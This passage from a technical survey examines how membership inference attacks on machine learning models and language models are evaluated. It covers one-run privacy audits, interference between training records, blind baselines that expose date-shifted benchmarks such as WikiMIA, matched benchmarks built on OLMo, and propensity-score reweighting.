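| 1,000 | 1/√n = 0.032 | 0.032 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1/√n = 0.010 | 0.010 | 1 |

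With α = 1/50,000, interference hardly matters. With α = 1/1,000, going from 1,000 to 10,000 test records makes the bound worse, because the interference error grows faster than the sampling error shrinks. With α = 1/√n, the interference error is 1 at every n, so the bound is uninformative for an advantage that can't exceed 1. The estimate is therefore guaranteed to converge only if α and β both shrink faster than 1/√n.

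### When the conditions hold

The best case is a regularised convex problem, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters. There α is of order 1/N, where N is the size of the whole training set, so the first two rows of the table are realistic for a model trained on 50,000 records. For neural networks, Even and colleagues rely on a result by Hardt, Recht and Singer that α is almost as small as 1/N for stochastic gradient descent that stops early, if the loss is smooth and can't change too steeply.

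The β condition holds exactly for a model that fits all its training records perfectly. The loss on each record is then zero whichever other records are in the training set, so β is zero. The condition holds approximately for large networks that come close to a perfect fit.

Ordinary deep learning may not meet both conditions at once. Early stopping keeps α small, but a network that stops early has usually not fitted all of its training data. Training until the network fits everything makes β small, but then the early-stopping result no longer applies. Large language models are a harder case because their loss on their own training text stays well above zero, and nobody has proved that either constant is small enough for them.

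Differential privacy also limits interference, but too weakly to help here. For losses between 0 and 1, a guarantee of ε = 1 ensures only that α is at most 0.46. Even ε = 0.01 allows α to be as high as 0.005, and with 1,000 test records the interference error could then reach 0.16.

The erratic algorithm that memorises everything or nothing exposes another limitation, because its one-run estimate never settles at 0.5, although the theorem seems to imply that it will. Both stability constants are zero, since replacing one training record does not change the algorithm's loss on fresh records, or on the other training records if both runs use the same random seed. The gap in the proof is that it treats the members' average score as if it depended only on the training records. The average also depends on the random choices made during training, which here decide whether it is 1 or 0. The theorem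 holds for deterministic training, or as a statement about the advantage at one fixed seed. An evaluator who wants the average over seeds should train at least a few models with different seeds and check how much the estimates vary.

The theorem covers the loss attack and extends to other attacks if their scores are also stable. This condition may be hard to meet for LiRA, which divides by the spread of a record's scores across shadow models. When that spread is small, a slight shift in the loss can produce a large shift in the score.

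Even and colleagues also prove that the causal advantage of the loss attack itself is small when the number of model parameters, D, is much smaller than the number of test records, n. If the parameters are bounded and the loss changes smoothly with them, the advantage is at most of order √(D·log(n)/n), plus an interference term like the one above. The square-root term is about 0.01 for a model with ten parameters and a million test records. For a network with more parameters than records, it exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative.

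A model with few parameters can't closely fit each of a million records, so its average loss on them stays close to its average loss on fresh ones. A one-run evaluation that finds almost no memorisation in such a model is therefore correct. But the finding applies to a model trained on about half a million test records together, and the same model trained on 20 records might memorise each of them strongly.

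Even and colleagues also ran the one-run procedure on the two linear-regression algorithms from their multi-run experiment. For each algorithm, the one-run and multi-run ROC curves nearly coincided. But both algorithms satisfy the stability conditions, so the test shows little about what happens when the conditions fail. Their neural-network experiments did not compare the two procedures.

### The privacy onion effect

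A few years earlier, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) had given direct evidence in *The Privacy Onion Effect* that neural networks' training records affect one another's exposure. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used LiRA to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 images was. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on random halves of the rest, and repeated the attack.

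LiRA originally had a TPR of 1.5% at an FPR of 0.01%. Leaving the 5,000 images in training but ignoring them in the scoring lowered the TPR to 0.1%. If each image's exposure did not depend on the other images, deleting the 5,000 from training should have given the same TPR for the remaining 45,000. Instead, the TPR after the deletion was 0.6%, because images that had looked safe became exposed once the more unusual images were gone.

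The researchers tested several other explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. The smaller dataset wasn't the cause, because deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before. The deletions also don't seem to have exposed the remaining images by freeing up room in a network that can memorise only so much. When the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, the remaining images stayed as exposed as they were after the deletion alone. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates.

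A small number of similar images were responsible. The researchers picked the ten images whose exposure had risen most, excluding any with duplicates. Deleting all 5,000 images had raised the attack's average advantage on these ten from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only 25 well-chosen images for each target raised it by 0.22, more than half of that increase. For ten targets chosen at random, deleting 25 images each raised the advantage by only 0.08. Even on images that the attack could barely detect, the advantage rose from 0.02 to 0.14 on average. Duplicates had the strongest effect. Deleting one or two copies of an image raised the advantage on it by 0.42 on average.

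These results fit the example of the two photographs of the boat, where including one makes including the other matter less. They are also compatible with a small α, because error stability concerns the average loss over all fresh records, and very few of those closely resemble any given training record. A one-run estimate of the average advantage can therefore be accurate even when the exposure of particular people depends heavily on who else is in the data. If a clinic deletes the records of patients who withdraw their consent, the patients most like them may become easier to detect, and an audit from before the deletion would not show this.

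### How much a one-run audit can find

Interference affects audits of differential privacy differently. An audit's lower bound on ε stays valid but may fall far below the true value. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) study when the bound approaches the algorithm's true ε as the number of guesses grows. The classic audit trains repeatedly on two datasets that differ in one record, and its bound can always approach the true ε with enough runs and well-chosen datasets. In one-run auditing, the bound sometimes stays below the true ε however well the auditor guesses.

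They illustrate the reasons with three toy algorithms, none of which offers any differential privacy (ε is infinite).

| Algorithm's output | What the auditor learns in one run | Best share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One training record, picked at random | One coin for certain, nothing about the others | Approaches 50% |
| All the training records with probability p, otherwise nothing | Usually nothing | 50% + p/2 |
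| Whether the number of 1s in the data is odd or even | Nothing about any single coin | 50% |

With the algorithm that publishes one record, the auditor could guess that record's coin and abstain on the rest. But a single guess is correct half of the time by luck, so it supports no lower bound. The second algorithm leaks everything, but only rarely, so a single run will probably not show the leak.

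The odd-or-even algorithm is an example of interference. Someone who knew every coin but one could work out the last coin exactly. Differential privacy accounts for such a person, but the auditor doesn't know the other coins, because they are being guessed at the same time. Keinan and colleagues prove that these three gaps account for the whole shortfall. The bound approaches the true ε if and only if the number of records exposed at close to the worst-case level grows without limit as the audit grows. This is always true of algorithms that process each record separately, but training a model usually means adding up the effects of many records.

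Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, reach a similar conclusion using information theory. They treat each coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel, the training algorithm, and the auditor's guess as the bit received. Differential privacy limits how reliably any bit can get through. If a received bit also depends on the other bits sent, the error rate stays above the minimum that the privacy guarantee allows, so the audit underestimates the leak. The errors can also be correlated, which makes an average over n guesses less certain than it would be with n independent guesses.

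Xiang and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that adds up the records, each a list of d numbers, and publishes the total with random noise added to each of the d coordinates. If d is at least as large as the number of canaries, the auditor can give each canary its own coordinate, with a 1 there and zeros elsewhere. The canaries then don't interfere, and one run works like many. If d is much smaller than the number of canaries, they have to share coordinates, and the run has only d independent sources of noise. They conclude that a one-run audit is impossible when d is too small. With d = 1 and 1,000 canaries, for example, the output is a single noisy count. Even an auditor who saw the exact count could do no better than guess the majority side for every coin, and would be right only about 51.3% of the time.

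A neural network can have millions of parameters, so an auditor who can insert artificial gradients and watch every update usually has enough dimensions to keep canaries from interfering. The one-coordinate canaries in the CIFAR-10 audit relied on this. With the same kind of canary, Xiang and colleagues obtained higher lower bounds than Steinke and colleagues, especially with only 1,000 canaries. Xiang and colleagues' method describes the privacy guarantee with a curve of error rates instead of a single ε and δ. It also detected a flawed version of DP-SGD that added too little noise, at privacy levels where the earlier method missed the flaw. But its statistical guarantee assumes that the guessing errors are independent, which the bound of Steinke and colleagues does not. The newer method is therefore the better choice unless the canaries might interfere, in which case it is unsafe.

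Xiang and colleagues recommend avoiding interference in every audit, but Keinan and colleagues found a case where some interference helps. They audited 100 steps of DP-SGD with 1,000 coordinates and a true ε of 2, making 100 guesses. The average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per coordinate and 0.62 with eight, and it fell again beyond a certain number. The two findings are compatible because Keinan and colleagues let the auditor abstain. Eight canaries on one coordinate are usually hard to tell apart, but occasionally all eight coins agree and the coordinate's total shows it. Without noise, this would happen for about eight of the 1,000 coordinates and reveal about 62 coins. Sharing coordinates therefore hurts an auditor who must guess every coin, but may help one who can guess only the clearest 100 of 8,000.

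They also propose an adaptive audit that reveals each coin to the auditor after the auditor has guessed it. Suppose five canaries share a coordinate and the total is 3. After seeing that two of the first four were in, the auditor knows that the fifth was in. The audit stays valid because the proof by Steinke and colleagues already lets the auditor know the earlier coins when guessing the next. In a simplified test with a single step of DP-SGD, the ordinary audit got worse beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept improving. The adaptive audit is harder to apply to a real network, because the auditor would have to work out how each revealed record shifted the scores of the others.

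Interference is hardest to avoid in a black-box audit, where the auditor can insert only ordinary records and see only the final model. Steinke and colleagues found that the lower bound rose and then fell as they added canaries, which they attribute to the model's limited capacity to memorise. *UniAud* (2025), a later auditing framework, also notes that black-box audits lose power as one run includes more test records. It adds that dependence between the records in real audit datasets weakens these audits further.

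One response is to choose canaries that interfere less. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record affects a model's predictions, to find canaries that are easy to detect but have little effect on one another. It then adjusts them so that the model's representations of them are as close to perpendicular as possible. This improved the audits and reduced the resources needed to make canaries by up to a factor of 100. Choosing records this way is legitimate in an audit of differential privacy, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible record. But it would bias an estimate of the causal advantage for a clinic's patients, who resemble one another more than the canaries do. Even with these canaries, black-box audits with one run remained weaker than audits with many runs.

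## Members and non-members from different populations

One-run audits require the developer to let the auditor randomly choose which examples to include before training. Outsiders testing a commercial language model can't do this, so they use the zero-run procedure. They usually run a cutoff test, which sorts documents into members and non-members by date.

### Testing a finished model

Most language model developers train on the same public sources, such as Wikipedia, out-of-copyright books and scientific preprints, so an old document from one of these sources is very likely a member. A document that appeared after the training cutoff, when the developer stopped collecting text, can't be one.

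Labels based on the date are therefore mostly right, but a document's age also affects its content and formatting. A page about the events of 2023 mentions 2023. Research topics, website templates and publishers' text formatting also change over time. A person who knew nothing about the model could use these differences to separate members from non-members quite well.

A blind baseline is a classifier that tries to separate members from non-members using only the records, with no access to the model. Its AUC is 0.5 in the game of Yeom and colleagues but can approach 1 in a cutoff test. If the blind baseline does as well as the attack or better, the attack's score is no evidence that the model has memorised anything, because the same score can be achieved without the model. The model may still have memorised a great deal.

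This problem arises when the adversary knows in advance which population the members come from. The mixture game of Humphries and colleagues also draws members and non-members from different populations, but its challenger picks the training hospital at random, so an adversary without the model can only guess. In a cutoff test, the members always come from the past, so an adversary without the model can do better than guessing if it can tell older records from newer ones.

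### How the problem came to light

Weijia Shi and colleagues released the best-known cutoff test, WikiMIA, in 2023. Its members are snippets of Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are snippets of event pages from after 1 January 2023. The test suits any language model trained between those dates. Their attack, Min-K%, uses only the tokens (words or pieces of words) to which the model gave the lowest probability, on the theory that unseen text contains more very unlikely tokens. On WikiMIA, the attack had an AUC of 0.74 against Meta's LLaMA-30B. On BookMIA, a companion set of famous older books and books from 2023 or later, it had an AUC of 0.88 against OpenAI's GPT-3.

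Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) review this early work, including some of their own, in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. In 2023, Meeus and co-authors built similar tests from scientific papers and from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, and reported AUCs of 0.68 and 0.86. Other researchers used these datasets or built their own in the same way, and the review counts at least ten new attacks that relied on such datasets.

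Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on members and non-members from the same population. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a randomly chosen test set. They ran five attacks on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and none exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any source except program code from GitHub.

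They then kept the Wikipedia members and replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards. In a separate test, they kept the original non-members but discarded any that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. The table gives the AUCs for the largest model. The reference attack subtracts the loss of another language model, and the compression attack divides the loss by the compressed size of the text. The neighbour attack compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered copies.

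| Attack | Random split | Random split, overlapping non-members removed | Non-members from August 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
| Neighbour | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The model is the same in every column, so the higher scores come from the choice of non-members. As in the hospital example, old Wikipedia articles outside the training set are neighbours, which the best attack can hardly tell from members, and new articles are outsiders. On average, more than 30% of an old non-member's seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for a new one, so the new articles were less familiar to the model. Duan and colleagues warn that a threshold set on new articles tests for an article's age. They couldn't reproduce the earlier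 experiments exactly because the test sets or the training data were unavailable, so they left open whether the date gap explained all of the earlier success.

Two groups answered much of that question in June 2024. Meeus and colleagues built a blind baseline, a simple classifier trained on counts of common words in 80% of the documents and tested on the rest. It had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, compared with 0.74 and 0.88 for the original attacks. The most predictive words were years on WikiMIA and fragments such as "didn" and "wasn" on BookMIA, because the older and newer books format contractions differently.

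The Gutenberg books show how hard such clues are to remove. The evaluators had already restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the word counter still had an AUC of 0.997, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text that it adds to each book. Cutting off the first and last tenth of every book lowered the AUC only to 0.89. The more recently digitised books also kept less old formatting and contained fewer racial slurs.

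Deduplication can create a distribution shift in a random split. On the Pile's random split, the word counter was close to chance on all seven sources tested, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. After the strict filter that produced the middle column of the table, its AUC rose to 0.73 on scientific preprints, 0.78 on biomedical papers and 0.86 on GitHub code. The filter removes ordinary non-members, which share stock phrases with the training data, and leaves unusual ones. On the biomedical papers, the best attack of Duan and colleagues scored 0.792 after filtering and the word counter 0.783, so the attack's rise from about 0.51 is weak evidence of memorisation. Duan and colleagues used the filter to study overlap and advised against building benchmarks that way. A milder filter, which removes a non-member only if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data, left most sources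 close to chance.

### Eight datasets without a model

The other paper, *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), introduced the name "blind baseline". It presents a blind attack for each of eight published test sets. Some of these attacks look for dates. Others count words, as above, or search for rare words and character sequences that occur almost only in members. The table compares each blind attack with the best previously reported attack on the same set, with all scores given as percentages.

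| Test set | Measure | Best attack with the model | Blind attack | What the blind attack uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2 | 94.7 | Words, including years |
| BookMIA | AUC | 88.0 | 91.4 | Words |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 79.6 | 79.9 | Rare words |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 74.5 | 75.3 | Words |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9 | 10.6 | Years in citations |
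| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 2.7 | Topical words |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5 | 8.9 | Characters lost in translation |
| Gutenberg | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8 | 55.1 | Formatting of the preface |

On WikiMIA, checking whether a snippet mentions a date from 2023 or later gave a TPR of 52.3%, higher than the best attack's. The word classifier's TPR of 94.7% at an FPR of 5% means that a blind player using it would win about 95% of even-odds rounds, against 69% for the attack, so the attack's advantage over that player is negative.

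The researchers who built several of these datasets had tried to avoid the problem. For LAION-MI, they needed non-members for a collection of English image captions, so they translated foreign captions into English and kept the ones hardest to tell from members on average. The translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so any caption that contained one was almost certainly a member. The Gutenberg set had a similar flaw. At some point the library changed the ending of its web links from .htm to .html, and this and other small changes in the preface identified more than half of the members at an FPR of 1%. Without the formatting, the text of the books still identified 16.6% of members at the same FPR.

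The evidence is weaker for some rows than for others. Duan and colleagues built the two "Temporal" sets to demonstrate the shift, and the blind attack wins there by less than one point. BookMIA's snippets come from only 100 books, so a classifier trained on some snippets can learn character names that recur in the others. When Das and colleagues kept every author's work on one side of the split, the blind AUC fell from 91.4% to 80.3%. That is still far above chance, but it is below the 88.0% of the attack on GPT-3, which may therefore have found some real memorisation. On WikiMIA and Gutenberg, the blind attack wins by too much for a similar doubt to matter.

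The month-against-month row shows a test of a remedy that Meeus and colleagues proposed. They compare documents from just before the training cutoff with documents from just after it, because the two groups should be nearly alike apart from membership. For OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data are known, the members were papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March. The word counter's AUC was 0.53, down from 0.69 on their earlier set of papers, and the attacks they tested were also close to chance. Some shift remained even across one month, as March papers were about 25 times as likely as February papers to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a computer-vision conference whose deadline fell in March. The method also needs a known cutoff and a source that publishes in bulk, so it suits preprints and news better than crime novels.

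### What a blind baseline leaves open

A blind baseline can detect differences between members and non-members only in the features it reads. On LAION-MI, a baseline that reads the images has a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 1%, while one that reads the captions has a TPR of 8.9%. An evaluator who had tried only the images would have concluded that the members and non-members matched. A low blind score is therefore only weak evidence that a test is sound, although a high score is strong evidence that it is unsound.

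A very high blind score also makes it hard to show that an attack works. As Meeus and colleagues point out, hardly any attack could beat an AUC of 0.99, so an evaluator who requires attacks to beat the baseline may wrongly conclude that the model memorises nothing.

Beating the baseline doesn't prove memorisation either, because an attack can infer a document's age from the model. A model whose training ended in 2022 will assign a much higher loss to a report of events in 2023 than to an old report that its developer happened to leave out, though it was trained on neither. An attack can use this difference to separate old documents from new ones, which is closer to property inference than to membership inference. A baseline that counts words may not separate them as well.

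One remedy is to replace the word counter with another model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables of data. The auditor keeps the test datasets and their labels but replaces the target with a "blind" model trained on different datasets. Any separation the auditor still finds must come from the data, so only accuracy above that level counts as a sign of membership. For a cutoff test on a language model, the substitute would also need the same cutoff as the target. A substitute trained on the news of 2023 would not assign it a high loss, and the baseline would be too low.

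Cutoff tests remain in use despite these problems, mainly because closed models offer few alternatives. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, acknowledge the flaw in WikiMIA but use it because it is one of the few tests that work on OpenAI's models. They also built a harder version from two editions of the same Wikipedia summaries. The member is the text from the end of 2016, and the non-member is the same summary after edits in 2024 or later. The two lengths are within 20% of each other. This removes most differences of topic, but a new edition may keep sentences from the old one, so the model may have seen part of a supposed non-member. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, still found that test sets gathered after a model's release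 recur in the studies they compared.

### Images and other media

Membership inference on models that read both images and text has the same problem. The standard benchmark, VL-MIA, pairs photographs from the training data with either photographs from after the model's training or images generated by DALL-E. Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, trained a classifier on the images alone and reached an AUC of 0.949 on the photographs and 0.729 on the DALL-E set. The original attacks reached at most 0.82 on the benchmark.

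In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) did better still with simpler features, such as textures and edges. Their table also includes text and has cases where the baseline loses. The scores below are AUCs, in percent.

| Test set | Best attack with the model | Baseline without the model |
|---|---|---|
| VL-MIA, photographs | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| VL-MIA, DALL-E images | 84.0 | 99.9 |
| WikiMIA-24 (the original recipe with newer non-members) | 99.8 | 99.9 |
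| Two editions of the same Wikipedia summaries | 64.0 | 57.7 |
| VL-MIA, short texts (32 tokens) | 96.2 | 84.9 |
| VL-MIA, longer texts (64 tokens) | 99.3 | 95.5 |

WikiMIA-24 appeared after the original WikiMIA was criticised, and it has the same flaw. The attacks do extract some signal from the model in the last three rows, but the baselines reach 85% and 95% on the short texts, so it is hard to say how much of that signal is memorisation.

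Miyamoto and colleagues also built a controlled replacement. They trained their own vision-language model on public data only, so that they could verify every label, and collected 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three training stages. Ten attacks had AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, which they describe as chance level. But with 1,000 images on each side, an AUC of 0.407 is about seven standard errors below 0.5, so that attack did reliably worse than chance. The non-members for that stage came from a different web collection, and the image-only classifier could still separate the two groups with an AUC of 0.583, higher than any attack's. Most likely, the non-members were easier for the model. The last stage gives the cleanest comparison because its non-members came from a held-out part of the same dataset. There the image-only AUC was 0.515 and the attacks scored between 0.484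 and 0.527, so their performance was near chance at that stage.

### Attacks on matched data

By 2025, researchers had reported both near-perfect attacks and attacks no better than guessing. Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) tried to explain the disagreement in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*. They ran each attack in 5,760 settings on the Pythia and OLMo families of open models, varying the text's source, its length, how it was cut and the model size. Members and non-members came from the official training and held-out sets. Most AUCs lay between 0.50 and 0.58, with the largest share between 0.50 and 0.52, and most attacks did no better than the simple loss attack and similar baselines.

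A small share of settings gave much higher scores, up to 0.81 on Pythia and 0.92 on OLMo. A researcher who happened to test in one of these settings would have reported a success. Luck can't explain 0.92, but it may explain some of the milder outliers. Chen and colleagues count an AUC above 0.55 as an outlier and allow tests with as few as 100 members and 100 non-members. At that size, an attack that only guesses would exceed 0.55 about one time in nine. Different attacks tended to succeed in different settings, so no single attack stood out.

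Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, give the most careful measurement so far of how well attacks work without a distribution shift. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose training data are all public. For each of nine sources, such as web pages, code and maths problems, they found documents that the developers had held out or never used. They discarded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-word sequences with the training data. A search program then picked the members that best matched the remaining documents in vocabulary, length and, where known, date. Where the developers had kept only documents above a quality score, the researchers took members from just above the threshold and non-members from just below it, much like the comparison around a cutoff date. On the matched documents, a word-counting blind baseline had an average AUC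 of 0.50, with a range of 0.48 to 0.52 across sources.

Two of the 18 attacks tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One was the compression attack from 2021, which is among the simplest. Its average AUC rose from 0.63 on the smallest model to 0.72 on the largest. *CheckMIABench* (2026), another benchmark with clean splits, also reports more limited performance.

The average hides how well the attacks did on maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the OLMo developers used in training, the five best attacks had an average AUC of 0.97 against the largest OLMo 2 model and 0.99 against the largest OLMo 3 model. Eight attacks that did reasonably well overall averaged 0.86 on three curated sets of maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't account for this, since one of the maths sets was among the easiest to detect although its members occurred only 1.25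 times each on average in training, while web pages that occurred nine times each were much harder to detect. The claim that membership inference fails on large language models whenever members and non-members match is therefore wrong for this kind of data.

Members and non-members may still differ in one way in this benchmark. The overlap filter removes non-members that share many phrases with the training data, but a member may have near-copies elsewhere in that data, which would lower its loss even if the developers had left it out. A word counter can't detect this difference. The effect is probably small for the maths set, which has few repeats, but it could account for part of the modest scores on web text.

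Small datasets and repeated training also favour the attacker. Duan and colleagues attacked models trained on the same text for between one and 14 passes, and attack success rose roughly in line with the number of passes. Developers usually make about one pass over the main training data but several over the smaller sets they use for fine-tuning, which specialises a model. Emelyanov and colleagues attacked fine-tuned models. They made 24 altered versions of each question and trained a detector on how the model's loss changed. With image datasets, the detector's AUC was between 96% and 99.7% when they tested it on the same model whose losses it was trained on.

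The detector compares a fine-tuned model with one that never saw the data, on the same questions, so differences between old and new questions can't raise its score. But fine-tuning also makes a model better at other questions in the same format. Part of the score may therefore come from the developer having tuned the model on this dataset, whichever questions it contained.

### Shifts that lower the score

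A shift raises an attack's score if it makes members look easier than non-members, and lowers it if it makes them look harder. Shi, Xiang and colleagues measured both effects with a mismatched version of their benchmark. For seven of the nine sources, they kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with an equal number of randomly chosen members with the same total length. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on at least three of the seven sources, and the largest change was 0.42.

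The direction of the effect was hard to predict. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the compression attack by 0.31, though both were tested on the same documents and models. An evaluator who compared the attacks on the mismatched set would have ranked them by how the mismatch affected each one. Cutoff-date tests are therefore a poor basis for choosing between attacks, even if only the relative scores are used.

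The format of the text can also make an attack go wrong on matched data. ReCaLL, the attack that reached 0.92 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, puts unrelated text in front of a record and measures how much this disturbs the model. On the matched maths problems, its AUC was 0.10. The problems share a rigid format, so the added text worked as a solved example and helped the model instead of disturbing it.

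### When the attacker's own data differ

A separate shift can arise between the target's training data and the data on which the attacker trains shadow or reference models. If members and non-members still come from one population, a blind baseline stays at chance, and a high score is still evidence of a leak. But the attacker's estimate of how the target would score a record it hadn't trained on becomes less accurate.

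For example, suppose the attacker's data contain few photographs of ships and the target's training data contain many. Every shadow model will have low confidence on ships, so the target's confidence will seem unusually high on all of them, and the attack will wrongly classify non-member ships as members. If the attacker has far more ships than the target, the target's confidence will seem ordinary even on ships it has memorised, and the attack will miss them.

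Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) tested five such shifts at several strengths in *Assessing Membership Inference Attacks under Distribution Shifts*. Three alter the records, by blanking out parts of them (cutout), by random jitter or by adding Gaussian noise. The other two alter the mix of labels or of some attribute. Some shifts reduced the attacks' success and others increased it, and the same shift could help one type of attack and hurt another. Evaluators therefore can't assume that poorly matched data makes an attacker weaker.

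Attackers of language models routinely face this shift because they must use whatever reference models already exist. Duan and colleagues tried several and found that most worked poorly. The ideal reference model would be trained on similar text but none of the same documents. Developers collect much the same web pages, however, so an existing reference model may have memorised the record being tested. The difference between the target and reference models' losses on that record then shrinks, and the attack misses a member.

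Attacks that learn from labelled examples have a similar weakness. The best such attack in the tests by Shi, Xiang and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.68 when its examples came from the same source as the records under test, and 0.61 when they came from the other eight sources. Another attack fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

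## Correcting for distribution shift by reweighting

An evaluator with a finished model often can't find non-members that match the members. If the non-members include at least a few examples of every kind found among the members, Even and colleagues correct for the mismatch by giving the underrepresented kinds more weight, a method from medical statistics.

### Weighting the non-members

In a hypothetical cutoff test, the 100 members are mostly old-style documents and the 100 non-members are mostly new-style ones. If the model hasn't trained on a document, it gives it a score of 0.6 if it is old-style and 0.3 if it is new-style. Training on a document adds 0.05 to its score.

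| Style | Members | Score | Non-members | Score | Weight of each non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 0.65 | 20 | 0.60 | 4 |
| New | 20 | 0.35 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The members average 0.59 and the non-members 0.36, so the raw advantage is 0.23. Only 0.05 of that comes from inclusion, and the rest comes from the difference in style.

To correct this, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict membership from the document alone, without the model. A blind baseline does the same, but here the classifier's output is used as the propensity score p, the probability that a document with these features is a member. In this example, p is 0.8 for old-style documents and 0.2 for new-style ones. Each non-member gets the weight p/(1 − p), which is the ratio of members to non-members among documents of its kind. The 20 old-style non-members then count as 80 and the 80 new-style ones count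 as 20, the same mix as among the members. Their weighted scores add up to 20 × 4 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 54. Dividing by the 100 members gives 0.54, the average the members would have scored if the developer had left them out. The corrected advantage is 0.59 − 0.54 = 0.05.

In symbols, with n₁ members and scores Y, the estimator is

(1/n₁) · Σ_members Y − (1/n₁) · Σ_non-members [p(X) / (1 − p(X))] · Y.

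Both sums are divided by the number of members, n₁, because the weights of the non-members add up to about n₁. In places, the paper's appendix divides by the number of non-members instead, which matters only when the groups differ in size. With only 10 old-style and 40 new-style non-members, the weights become 8 and 0.5 and the weighted scores still add up to 54. Dividing by 50 would give an average score of 1.08, but scores can't exceed 1.

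The same weights correct the ROC curve. The TPR doesn't change, since the members are the target population. The corrected FPR is the total weight of the non-members above the threshold, divided by n₁. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack in the example flags exactly the old-style documents. Its TPR is 80%, and reweighting raises its FPR from 20% to 80%, so at this threshold the attack detects only style.

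### Predicting the missing score instead

Even and colleagues also describe two estimators that rely less on the weights. Outcome regression fits a model that predicts a non-member's score from its features, then applies it to the members to estimate the score each would have had if left out of training. The estimated effect is the average difference between the members' actual and predicted scores. In the example, a good regression predicts 0.6 and 0.3, and every member's score is 0.05 above its prediction, so the estimate is 0.05, which is correct.

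A poor regression might ignore style and predict 0.36 for everything, which brings back the raw advantage of 0.23. The doubly robust estimator corrects this by subtracting the weighted average of the regression's errors on the non-members. Old-style non-members score 0.24 above the prediction and new-style ones 0.06 below it. With weights of 4 and 0.25, these errors add up to 18, or 0.18 per member, so the corrected advantage is 0.23 − 0.18 = 0.05. If the regression is right but the weights are wrong, the errors average zero for each kind of document and the correction vanishes. The estimator converges to the right answer if either the regression or the weights are right. All the corrected results below use weighting alone.

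### How large the error can be

Theorem 6.4 of the paper bounds the error of the weighted estimate for the loss attack. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the records in each group are independent draws, and that the classifier learned from other data. (An evaluator can split the data in two, use each half to weight the other, and average.) With n test records, and with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−t) for a constant C, the error is of order

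Δ + (1/η)·√(t/n) + √(n·t·α²) + √(n·t·β²).

The terms in α and β are the stability terms from the one-run bound, and nobody has shown that these terms are small for large language models.

Δ is the average gap between the weights the evaluator uses and the correct ones. Only a better classifier reduces it, so adding test records doesn't help. Small errors in p can change the corrected advantage a good deal. If the classifier in the example gave 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights would be 3 and 0.33 and the corrected advantage would be 0.15, three times the true value. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n₁, a common variant, would give 0.08.

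The number η measures overlap. The theorem requires every kind of record found among the members to have a propensity score of at most 1 − η, so no weight exceeds (1 − η)/η. The table shows how many test records are needed to bring the second term down to 0.1, ignoring constants and setting t to 1.

| η | Largest weight | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10,000 |
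| 0.01 | 99 | 1,000,000 |

Large weights make the estimate less precise because it then depends on a few records. By a standard formula from survey sampling, the 100 weighted non-members in the example carry about as much information as 31 unweighted ones.

### Four experiments

In three of the four experiments, Even and colleagues had a reference for comparison because they could also test the attack on non-members from the members' own population.

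| Model | Members and non-members | Raw AUC | Corrected AUC | Reference AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a penalty | Features with shifted averages | 0.669 | 0.562 (true p), 0.595 (learned p) | 0.561 |
| Linear regression with differential privacy | Features with shifted averages | 0.616 | 0.503 (true p), 0.512 (learned p) | 0.504 |
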